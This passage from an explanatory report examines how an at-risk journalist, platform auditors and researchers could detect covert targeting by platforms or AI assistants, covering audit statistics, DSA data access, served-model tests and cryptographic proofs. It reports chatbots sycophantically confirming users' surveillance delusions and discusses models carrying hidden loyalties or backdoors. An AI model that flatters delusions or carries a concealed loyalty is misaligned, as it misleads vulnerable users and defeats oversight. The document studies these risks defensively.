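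The psychiatrist John Torous said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients that never came. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Individual cases do show how chatbot use and psychosis can become linked. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI while medication was having little effect.

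Conversation logs show more directly what chatbots tell people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Across all subjects, they found a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In one group of these, Claude endorsed claims of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidental timing as proof. Users rarely tested such beliefs against reality.

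The software assessed only the text of these conversations, so it could not determine whether any of the users really were under surveillance. But Claude couldn't determine that either, and a glitch would not have justified the word "CONFIRMED" even if the user really was a target.

Press reports contain similar cases. Psychiatric Times (2025) mentions a chatbot that agreed with a user that the government had him under surveillance and his neighbours were spying on him.

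### Why an assistant can err in both directions

If Selma asks an assistant whether someone is targeting her, it can rely only on what she tells it. It can't check the bank's records or X's ranking settings, and it usually doesn't know how many other people had the same trouble that week. It might agree with her because training has rewarded agreement. It might also treat her question as a symptom, since safety training teaches models to watch for people in crisis.

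*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors. In late 2025, the researchers sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The simulated user began with ordinary worries about work and data privacy and gradually became psychotic. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated him as possibly ill. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and advised him to stop talking to it. By then he had said only that he had slept badly, that he worried about being watched through his devices, and that he wondered whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them.

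Each model went through the script only once, and newer models have since appeared. The design also leaves out users like Selma. On day 10, the invented user asked whether coordinated efforts were likely to be targeting people like him. The researchers wrote this question to test whether a model would clearly reject the idea. Rejecting it would be right for that user but could be dangerously wrong for an exiled journalist. Developers who train models only on tests like this could make them worse at helping real targets.

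A newer model does not necessarily handle delusions better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and checked how various models would have replied. It found no reliable link between a model's release date and how often it showed behaviours that encourage delusions. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from about 32 percent of replies for GPT-4-turbo to about 50 percent for the later GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate by about 4 percentage points. A worried person who returns to the same conversation every night may therefore get worse answers than a short test would suggest.

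An assistant can mislead someone even if everything it says is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs while talking to a chatbot that could say only true things. Some still became convinced of a falsehood, because the chatbot chose truths that supported it. An assistant helping Selma collect examples of state harassment could mislead her in the same way.

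An AI assistant's practical advice may also be poor. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts grade 268 answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The questions were about partners who spy on or harass people through technology, and 86 percent of the answers were found to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. Some named static on calls or odd text messages as signs of spyware, which the researchers, drawing on their work with survivors, do not consider reliable. Many did not warn that changing a password or deleting an app can provoke the abuser. The models are now old, but the list of errors is still useful for checking any assistant's advice.

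A better answer would tell Selma what the assistant can't know, explain which checks could distinguish between the possible causes, and ask how she is coping. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) describes the clinical principle behind that question, which is to acknowledge a person's distress without endorsing the belief. This works equally well when the belief may be true. If Selma suspects the assistant itself, she should ask a person or a service from another company.

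### A procedure for one case

Victims, rights groups and platform safety teams can use the steps below. Threats of violence or thoughts of suicide need emergency help immediately, whether or not targeting is later confirmed.

1. Keep a dated record. Selma should write down each event on the day it happens, with the most likely innocent explanation beside it. She should also note the days on which nothing went wrong. A fixed period, such as two months, and a limit of a few minutes a day will keep the record from taking over her life.
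2. Preserve the originals. These include notices, reference numbers and complete emails. An email's header lists the servers that handled it and can help to expose a forged sender, but a screenshot of the message usually leaves it out. She should store copies on a device and account that nobody else can reach, and should not wipe a suspect phone before an expert has examined it.
3. Check simple causes first. A forgotten filter may be sending the funder's emails to spam, an old laptop may still be logged in to her account, or the bank may have an outdated address. A quick search may reveal an outage or a ranking update that affected everyone.
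4. Compare with a similar account. A colleague with a similar audience can run the same search, post at the same time or apply for the same service. They should agree beforehand on what would count as a difference, and repeat the test several times, because platforms often treat two ordinary users differently.
5. Ask an independent technical examiner. The examiner should have no ties to the suspected attacker or to the company whose system is in question, and should be free to report that nothing is wrong. Prakash and colleagues describe specialist clinics that examine devices for victims of abusive partners, but knew of only three in the United States. Some digital rights groups run helplines for journalists and activists.

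Support for distress should begin with the first step. Sleep, company and treatment help a real target keep working and an ill person recover. Offering them only after an investigation finds no evidence of targeting implies that the person is ill. An investigator can honestly tell Selma that she is clearly under great strain and that nobody knows the cause yet.

The investigator's report should describe what the tests covered, as in "We found no restriction on your account in May," which someone can check. A safety team could not know enough to say "Nobody is targeting you."

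### Results that would lower suspicion

Selma and the investigator should decide before they start which results would count as evidence against targeting. They should be less suspicious if the same fault affected many people with no political activity, if her colleague's account behaves the same way, or if the company names a specific cause that fits the dates.

The record of ordinary days allows another test. Suppose Selma believes that someone interferes when she publishes. She publishes on 10 of 60 days and records 12 unrelated failures over the whole period. If the failures fell at random, about two would land on publishing days, so two or three would count against her theory. Six or more would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But even that result could have an innocent cause, since she probably uses more services on publishing days, so more can fail.

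The absence of a sign is also evidence. If 90 percent of targets show a certain sign, 1 percent of other people do, and Selma does not, the probability that she is a target drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 490. The drop is much smaller if a careful attacker could avoid producing the sign.

If people treat every test that finds nothing as proof of a cleverer attacker, no investigation can help. Someone who really is facing a clever attacker will find this hard to accept, so closing the case provisionally may help. The investigator can write down the date, the remaining doubts and the kind of new event that would justify reopening it.

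### What spyware leaves behind and a ranking change does not

Spyware is an easier case because it has to run on the target's device. It may leave records of unfamiliar processes, unusual crashes, the link that delivered it or connections to servers that researchers have tied to a particular product. The Mobile Verification Toolkit, which Amnesty International published in 2021, searches a copy of a phone's data for such traces. A second laboratory can check the result using the same copy.

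A clear match can confirm that spyware infected the phone, even if Selma can't say when or how, but it doesn't always show who ordered the attack. A clean result is weaker evidence, since some spyware deletes its traces and phones keep many records only briefly. Prakash and colleagues add that spyware can survive a factory reset on some modified phones, so wiping a phone may destroy the evidence without removing the spyware.

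A ranking change happens on the company's servers. Selma's followers receive a list of posts that has already been ranked, and nothing on their phones or hers records the score her post would otherwise have had. Searching every device she owns would therefore not show whether someone had penalised her account. She can compare what different accounts see, or demand her data as Danny Mekić did, but the company holds the records that would settle the question.

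Confirmed spyware would still justify a higher prior for the rest of Selma's case, because it would show that someone had made a considerable effort to target her in particular. If her prior rose from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, the sign that once gave a probability of 65 percent would give 96 percent. The spyware would not prove that the same attacker had tampered with her ranking or her bank account.

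## Auditing platforms and models for hidden targeting

The records that could settle Selma's case are on servers she can't reach, so she needs help from someone with more accounts, more data or more legal power. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the biggest platforms already assess their own risks every year, and independent auditors check their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) explains that these reports cover systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and threats to children or to free expression. The reports describe how a platform treats its users in general, so they would almost certainly miss the targeting of a few people.

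### Why a random sample misses the targets

On a platform with 10 million users, 100 of whom are targets, a random sample of 10,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one target (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). Auditors would need to sample about 300,000 users to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Platform-wide averages wouldn't reveal the targeting either. If an attacker halved the views of all 100 targets, average views would fall by 0.0005 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

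Auditors therefore have to sample people at risk. Suppose 50 of the 100 targets are among 2,500 exiled journalists and organisers, a rate of 1 in 50, the same as Selma's prior earlier. A random sample of 150 people from this group has a 95 percent chance of including at least one target. The auditors must then test each person separately, because three targets with halved views would lower the average for all 150 by only 1 percent. The audit would also miss the other 50 targets, because nobody had thought to include them in the group.

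A list of people at risk is dangerous because it would save a hostile agency the work of finding exiles and their accounts. If it included notes on their troubles, it would resemble the dossiers such agencies already compile. Rights groups that know these people can keep the names and give auditors only codes.

Auditors should also avoid giving the platform a list of only the 150 accounts. An insider could leak it, and an owner penalising people could lift the penalties on everyone listed until the audit was over. Mixing in several thousand ordinary accounts makes both harder. Even well-known people may need protection. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, withheld the names of the 67 accounts they studied because someone could have used the results to target them.

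### How many observations one account needs

Suppose a follower who opens the app has a 10 percent chance of seeing a given post by Selma's colleague but only a 7 percent chance of seeing one by Selma. The usual formula for the number of observations needed per account is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called its power. A larger penalty takes fewer observations to detect. If Selma's posts had a 5 percent chance of appearing, about 430 observations per account would be enough.

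These observations have to be independent, but in practice they rarely are. Fifty checks by one follower all reflect that follower's habits and history with Selma. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of checks per follower and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 50 checks each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so the auditors would need about 8,000 checks per account, from 160 followers instead of 27. Checks of the same post by different followers can also be correlated, which would raise the number further.

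Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok audit shows how badly an auditor can go wrong by treating repeated measurements of the same videos as independent. To test whether TikTok was suppressing one side in disputes over Donald Trump, US immigration enforcement, and Israel and Palestine, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour for most of April 2026. This gave them 556,946 observations. When they treated each one as independent, the gap between the sides looked overwhelming, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ that so large a gap would arise by chance.

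But a video's views at three o'clock are almost the same as its views at two. When Ibrahim and Girmay reduced the data to one value per account, the gap disappeared. The side that had seemed suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic. The account-level test still found that videos critical of Trump or supportive of Palestinians got more reactions per view, so it could detect real differences. It ruled out moderate or large suppression of either side as a group, but penalising one of the 67 accounts would hardly have changed the result.

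Running many tests at once can also produce more false alarms than correct detections. About three of the 150 people in the sample are targets. If the auditors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each test, they should expect about seven false alarms and two or three correct detections, so roughly three in four of the people they flag would not be targets.

They could divide the 5 percent by 150, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. But they would then need about 3,400 independent observations per account, or 20,000 with the correlation above. Retesting only the people flagged in the first round, using new observations, needs less data. On average, this would leave fewer than one false alarm and about two of the three targets. However, a retest removes only errors due to chance. If Selma's followers are simply less active than her colleague's, the test will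 flag her both times.

### Twin accounts

A twin-account test compares how a system treats two accounts that differ only in the trait under suspicion. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes the classic version, in which several people who differ only in, say, skin colour try to enter the same nightclub.

To test an online platform for hidden targeting, an auditor sets up two accounts with the same age, language, location and habits, and first measures how differently the platform treats them while they still match. The auditor then changes one thing on one account, such as the name or the political subject of its posts, and has both accounts post or search at the same times. The test has to run until it reaches the sample size chosen in advance, because stopping at the first striking difference produces more false alarms.

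This works well for finding a rule that reacts to a name or a topic, but poorly if someone has attached a penalty to Selma's account, since a new twin wouldn't have the penalty. The auditor then has to use a real colleague's account as the twin, and that account will differ from Selma's in other ways.

*Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) found large differences in visibility between seemingly similar accounts on X. The researchers scored about 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election by view count, adjusted for each author's popularity. The Kyiv Independent's typical post scored about 12 times as high as a typical post from the Russian state outlet RT, although the two had comparable popularity. Trump's typical score was about four times Kamala Harris's. The researchers could not establish the cause without access to the ranking system,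 and they found no systematic penalty on particular viewpoints or communities.

Posts with links to other sites scored much lower, by a factor of about eight in the Ukraine data and four in the election data. A journalist who links to every article she publishes could therefore look shadow banned compared with a colleague who posts only comments. An auditor should compare posts of the same type before comparing people.

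### Automated test accounts

Auditors can use software to run many accounts at once and record what each one sees. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), they usually start with a question and design user profiles and sequences of actions to answer it. They then have to make the platform treat the accounts as real users. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts by having them watch left-leaning or right-leaning election videos. They then used about 60 recommended videos per account to check whether TikTok had learned the account's leaning, and excluded accounts that still failed this check after retraining.

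*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a larger audit, in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 US election. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts from outside a user's own network. This finding is about groups, but auditors could also look for targeting of individuals by having test accounts follow Selma and her colleague and record whose posts appear.

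Audits can miss hidden targeting mainly because a platform may treat test accounts differently from real people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five test accounts near the end of an audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. They also found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and didn't stay valid for long. An audit that finds no targeting therefore can't rule it out a few months later.

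Checking real accounts from outside avoids some of these problems. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) used software to check more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020, when the company still denied shadow banning and blamed some restrictions on bugs. The software looked for three kinds of restriction: accounts missing from search suggestions, accounts missing from search results, and tweets that Twitter had replaced with a notice that they were unavailable.

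Researchers started from four groups of users and followed the replies and retweets outward. The share of accounts with at least one restriction was 0.50 percent around members of the French parliament, 0.74 percent around celebrities, 1.97 percent around suspected bots and 2.34 percent around randomly chosen users.

Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that random bugs were an unlikely explanation for the restrictions, because such bugs would have spread them fairly evenly across accounts. In one cluster of 703 accounts, 45 percent were restricted, which a random bug would almost never produce. Users with a restricted neighbour in the network were nearly four times as likely as others to be restricted themselves.

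This was strong evidence against Twitter's account of events but weak evidence of political targeting, because people who interact tend to behave alike, so an ordinary spam rule would also affect them in clusters. A later study of about 25,000 US accounts, which Ibrahim and Girmay summarise, found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

Search tests of this kind produce few false alarms, because an account either appears or it doesn't. They would probably have detected Danny Mekić's restriction. They can't detect that a post has dropped from third place to 40th in a follower's feed.

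### Data from the people who follow her

To measure a drop like that, auditors need to know what Selma's followers see. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds, or to request their own data from the platform and share it. The volunteers should follow both Selma and the colleague, so that each person's habits affect both accounts equally. The auditors then count how often each account's posts appeared. Where possible, they should collect only those posts, because a complete feed also reveals a volunteer's friends and interests.

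The Instacart test described earlier used real customers in much the same way. Ibrahim and Girmay cite another example, in which account-level viewing records contradicted the popular claim that YouTube's algorithm drives users towards radical content.

Volunteers are not typical users, because people who agree to help Selma probably read her more often than her other followers do. The ranking system has probably learned this, so a penalty might look smaller among volunteers than it really is. Data from an extension has an advantage over data from the platform, which could leave out anything it wanted to hide. But neither source reveals why a post was missing. A recorded feed includes only the posts that were shown, without the scores of the posts that weren't.

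### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law offers researchers a way to get data that volunteers can't supply. Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two routes to access. The route under paragraph 12 covers data already public on the platform and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

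Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which is more useful for finding hidden targeting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including the content that individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of platform experiments and logs of changes to moderation systems. In principle, a researcher could use these to compare 150 people at risk with similar users and look for unexplained differences in reach.

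An application goes through several steps:

1. Researchers affiliated with a research institution describe the systemic risk they want to study, the data they need and how they will protect it. They also commit to publishing their results free of charge.
2. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, and for most big platforms that country is Ireland.
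3. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a formal request for the data or explains why it can't. It may take longer if it gives reasons.
4. The platform can ask for changes, for example if it doesn't have the data. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, but they may lead to stricter conditions, such as letting researchers analyse the data only inside a secure system.

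Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and coordinators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any in mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers have also had trouble getting public data. The Commission has fined X under the DSA, and in July it accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

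The law now also covers an AI assistant, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The deadline for meeting the extra duties is the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

Even when it works, Article 40 will not give Selma a way to have her own case investigated. Researchers must study systemic risks, so they would have to ask a broader question, such as whether platforms restrict exiled journalists more than other users. The delay of several months is also too long for someone who is losing her audience now. Coordinators publish an overview of every request, which could alert an attacker. And the platform supplies the data, so an owner willing to penalise Selma secretly might also be willing to alter it.

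Because no study under paragraph 4 has been completed, the best evidence of what auditors can learn from internal data comes from research that platforms chose to support. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, which used a randomly chosen group of users whom Twitter had kept off its algorithmic timeline. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, but the researchers found no significant link between individual politicians' party and how much they were amplified. Even with excellent data, auditors can therefore get different results for a group than for its individual members.

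### Reading the logs

An auditor inside the company can look for the penalty itself. The auditor first lists every control that can affect a single account, such as labels, multipliers, blocked search terms and special instructions for an assistant. The auditor then retrieves every use of these controls, with the time, the stated reason, and the employee or program responsible. Finally, the auditor can rerun old rankings without the suspicious setting to see where Selma's posts would have appeared.

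This approach also solves the sampling problem, because the auditor can search all 10 million accounts, rather than a sample, for settings that apply to fewer than, say, 50 people. The auditor doesn't need a list of at-risk journalists, and the search could find targets whom nobody had thought to include. Most results will be innocent, such as a label that engineers attached to their own test accounts, so someone still has to review them.

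No public audit seems to have searched a platform's logs in this way. Mekić's lawsuit is a small substitute, because a court made X explain how its system had handled one account.

Logs are most useful for catching an insider who can't erase them. They can also expose an outsider's campaign if they include the complaints that led to a restriction, since hundreds of new accounts complaining on the same day would stand out. They offer less protection against the owner, who may control both the setting and the log, unless the system is designed so that changes to the log can be proved. A list of settings would also miss a penalty that a ranking model has learned, so the auditor should compare the reactions the model predicts for Selma's posts with the actual reactions of readers who see them.

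### Why an explanation from the platform is not enough

A platform can respond to an inquiry with a reason that is true but irrelevant. Suppose it tells Selma that it reduced her reach because she posted 12 links in an hour. She can confirm that she did, but not whether a thousand other people did the same and kept their reach.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never show that a platform isn't hiding the real reason for a decision. They compare the platform to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A platform can make a decision for a forbidden reason, then find a harmless rule that would have produced the same result for that person and present it as the explanation. The rule fits the person's data and the decision, so she can't show that it is false.

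If a platform lies about a decision by explaining it with a harmless rule, users can detect the lie only when that rule contradicts the decision someone else received. Users could pool their explanations to look for such contradictions, but when Le Merrer and Trédan tested this with a model trained on German credit records, the chance of finding one was low.

This doesn't mean that platforms usually lie. The crude filter that X blamed in Mekić's case may well have been the real cause. An explanation is still useful because it commits the company to a rule, and an auditor can use twin accounts or logs to check whether the company applies it to everyone.

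### Which model answered

An assistant rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single strange reply reveals little about the model behind it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes comparing many answers statistically. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a reference copy of the advertised model, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. One common way is to measure how much the two sets differ, randomly divide all the answers into two new groups thousands of times, and count how often those groups differ at least as much as the original sets.

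*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test to audit unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The audit covered eight model configurations from three providers, using mathematics and science questions and sets of harmful requests. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones in both mathematics and science. A separate method of identifying models supported this finding. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

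To test what Selma receives, the auditor has to send the prompts from her account, since the provider may serve everyone else the normal model. The auditor should use new conversations with memory switched off, or her saved preferences will make her answers differ for harmless reasons. The test should include the kinds of work she does, not just mathematics.

The reference copy is often the hardest thing to get. With an open-weight model, the auditor can run an independent copy. With a closed model, the only reference may be the same company's service on other people's accounts, so the auditor should use several accounts and compare them with one another first. Companies often test changes on some users, and Selma could be in such a group by chance. A significant result shows only that her answers differ. The cause could be another model, a compressed version of the same model or a line in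 the system instructions.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

If every user gets the same disloyal model, comparing one user's copy with another's won't reveal the problem. Outside testing can also miss a loyalty that appears only under narrow conditions. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining tests of a model's behaviour with inspection of its internals and training data. This inspection requires the developer's cooperation.

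One proposed audit starts with the model's files. The developer keeps a signed record of each approved version, including a hash, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Checking the running model against that hash can reveal whether someone has swapped it. The same check should cover system instructions, which are easier to replace. A matching hash proves only that users are getting the approved version, so inspectors also have to examine how that version was made.

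Banerjee and Aarne recommend running tests throughout training instead of only at the end. Inspectors with access to the model's parameters can search for internal patterns that suggest tampering, and can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss. Records of where the training data came from and who changed it can help trace suspicious behaviour to its source. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each new version before release, with logs that nobody can alter undetected.

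Banerjee and Aarne describe all of these methods as significantly underdeveloped. Frontier models are so large that a full inspection is expensive, and nobody can reliably trace every behaviour back to the data that caused it. An inspector who finds nothing therefore can't certify that a model is loyal to its users. They recommend continuing to monitor models after release, limiting what models can do on their own, and using models from different developers to check one another's work. Selma can do a simple version of this cross-checking by asking assistants from two unrelated companies the same important question, though a disagreement would usually have an innocent cause.

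### What each method can catch

In the table, a false alarm means that an auditor suspects deliberate targeting when there is none. The 5 percent figures cover only errors due to chance. The table counts a state only where that state can compel the owner.

| Method | Control positions it can catch | Access needed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-account test | Owner, state, insider or disloyal model, if the system reacts to a trait that the twin can copy | Two or more ordinary accounts | 5% per test with enough independent observations; much higher if the twins differ in other ways |
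| Automated test accounts | Owner, state or insider; an outsider who floods search results | Accounts that the platform treats as real users | Low for whether an account is missing from search; high if auditors assume that the cause was deliberate |
| Donated data | Owner, state or insider who changes a feed; some outside attacks | Consent from many followers, often more than 100 | 5% per test at best; higher if volunteers read one account more than the other |
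| Article 40 data | Insider; owner or state if the data is complete; outsider if it includes complaints | A research institution, an approved application and secure handling | Moderate, and high when auditors compare many people without correction |
| Internal logs | Insider; outsider through complaint records; owner or state only if they can't alter the logs | Company cooperation or a legal order | Low for whether a setting exists; moderate for why someone applied it |
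| Test of the served model | Owner, state or insider who gives one user a different model or instructions | The user's account, a trusted reference and many answers | 5% per test; higher if memory or settings differ |
| Inspection for hidden loyalties | Disloyal model, and possibly whoever tampered with it | Model parameters, training data and development records | Unknown, because the methods are immature |

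## Choosing safeguards and testing them against each attacker

Selma, the exiled journalist, can rarely prove that someone is targeting her, so the most valuable safeguards protect her even if she never notices an attack. Some safeguards make it technically hard to single her out. Others restrict what employees, officials or the model can do to her, or give her reasons, a warning or a remedy afterwards. For each safeguard, an assessor should ask what an attacker in each control position would try next.

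### Making it hard to single anyone out

A service has non-targetability if nobody, including its operator, can single out one user without affecting many others or risking exposure. The best-described attempt is the system of servers that Apple uses for AI requests too demanding for a phone. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, non-targetability means that an attacker can't go after the data of particular users without trying to compromise the whole system. Several measures work together to achieve this:

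1. The phone leaves anything that identifies the user out of the request's routing information. It attaches a single-use credential made with a blind signature, which lets Apple sign the credential without seeing it. Apple can later confirm that the credential is valid but not whose it is.
2. A relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, the software that distributes requests, offers the phone a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer Selma towards a server that someone has tampered with.
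4. Each server presents cryptographic evidence of the software it runs. The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple can't remove an entry from that log undetected.
5. The server answers and then deletes the request. Apple's staff have no remote access that would let them read it in the meantime.

Apple built this to keep requests secret, not to guarantee equal treatment, but hiding who sent a request also makes it hard to give one person worse answers. Suppose 10,000 servers handle 10 million requests a day, and an attacker has tampered with ten of the servers. If Selma sends 20 requests a day, fewer than one of her 600 requests a month will reach a tampered server on average, while those ten servers will receive about 300,000 requests from other people. The attacker would have to tamper with most of the servers to reach most of Selma's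 requests.

The weak point is what Selma writes. A request to summarise her email contains her name, and a tampered server could search for it. A model with a hidden loyalty could also detect her name, and it would run on every server and pass every check of the software. Researchers who inspect the published software might find an instruction that names her, but they couldn't read a tendency trained into the model in the same way.

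Apple also writes the software on the phone, so a dishonest owner could try to change what the phone sends. Outsiders can check some of this. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026) reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on the phone and opened its hidden interfaces to send their own test questions. Auditors could use similar access to compare the answers different phones receive.

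In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the requirements are unchanged but that the full set of protections will arrive gradually over the summer. Hardware from at least two independent suppliers has to attest to the software wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Involving more companies adds potential witnesses to an attack, but Apple, Google and NVIDIA are all American, so one government could in principle send orders to all three.

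### What an anonymous service can't do

A server that keeps nothing can't build a profile of Selma. Her phone can store her preferences and send the relevant ones with each request, so an assistant could still take into account that she writes in two languages. But a feed like X's predicts her reactions from what she and other people liked in the past, and the platform has to keep that long record and link it to accounts. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, notes that if Apple trained models on users' requests, the models would retain some of that data. Apple could then no longer promise that it keeps nothing from a request.

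Non-targetability therefore suits an assistant that answers one question at a time, and perhaps a search engine. It suits a personalised feed much less, and it can't work for a bank, which has to know whose account it is locking.

It also makes covert repression harder to detect. OpenAI learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" because it could see what one user had asked ChatGPT over many sessions. A company that can't connect a user's requests can't notice that the same person keeps profiling dissidents. An assistant that protected Selma perfectly from its operator would give her persecutors the same privacy. Developers have to choose between these protections or offer them in different products, and neither option protects her fully.

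### Proving that a ranking program ran as published

A platform needs information about its users to personalize their feeds, but it could still use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ranks everyone's posts with the same program. Such a proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that locks in the model's parameters. When it ranks posts, it also produces a proof that the ranking came from those parameters. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less. According to Fortune (2023), the computer scientist Daniel Kang built such a proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm soon after Twitter published the code. The developer Giza describes a working version on a small site, Rekt News, where readers' browsers can check that each recommendation came from the published program.

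Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used this method to test for censorship. They trained a small recommender on about 900,000 film ratings and asked whether a given film ranked lower than the model's own scores implied. To find a film's proper place, they had the model score a random sample of other films and proved each score. The number of samples follows from a standard formula:

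n = ln(20) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the error allowed in the film's position, as a share of all films. With this many samples, the estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of being too high by more than ε, and the same chance of being too low by more than ε. An audit with an allowed error of 5 percent requires 600 samples and costs $0.42, and one with an allowed error of 1 percent requires 14,979 samples and costs $10.59.

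Both prices work out at about $0.0007 per score, so proving the scores of all 1,700 or so candidate posts for one X feed would cost about $1.20. An auditor who picked 100 of Selma's followers' feeds at random could have them checked for $120. If users opened the feed 100 million times a day, proving every ranking would cost $120 million a day. X's models are also much larger than the one in the experiment, which would raise the cost, although methods have improved since 2024. For feeds, this method is therefore suited to spot checks, and the auditor has to choose which rankings to check.

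Proofs for language models take more computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens takes close to 15 minutes on a data-centre chip. They also list a much faster system from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is faster than most people read, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered proofs of this kind as a product.

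Customers who accept a weaker guarantee can use faster checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with a full cryptographic proof that took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The lighter method took about 6 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and far less to prove each part the customer asked to see. Its guarantee is weaker because of the assumptions it relies on.

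### Why a correct calculation can still be unfair

A proof shows that the platform followed its formula but not that the formula treats people fairly. Suppose the published program multiplies every post's score by an "account factor", which is 1 for almost everyone and 0.5 for Selma. The proof would confirm that the platform correctly reduced her post's score from 0.40 to 0.20. To protect her, the platform would also have to commit to everyone's account factors in advance and prove how many people have an unusual one.

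Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the 2025 version of X's published code depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released. The parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them were among the hardest to inspect. A proof that covered only the published code would not check what the unreleased parts supplied.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their method also doesn't protect against someone who manipulates the training data. If the platform used doctored records to train a model to predict little interest in Selma, it could still prove every step of the training and every score that followed. The proof also wouldn't protect her from an outsider's false complaints, because a platform that restricts her after a thousand complaints may be following its published rules exactly.

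A platform can prove fairness separately, as *FairZK* (2025) does for small models, but someone must first decide what counts as fair. A test that compares groups would miss a penalty on one person.

### Two approvals and a log that reveals tampering

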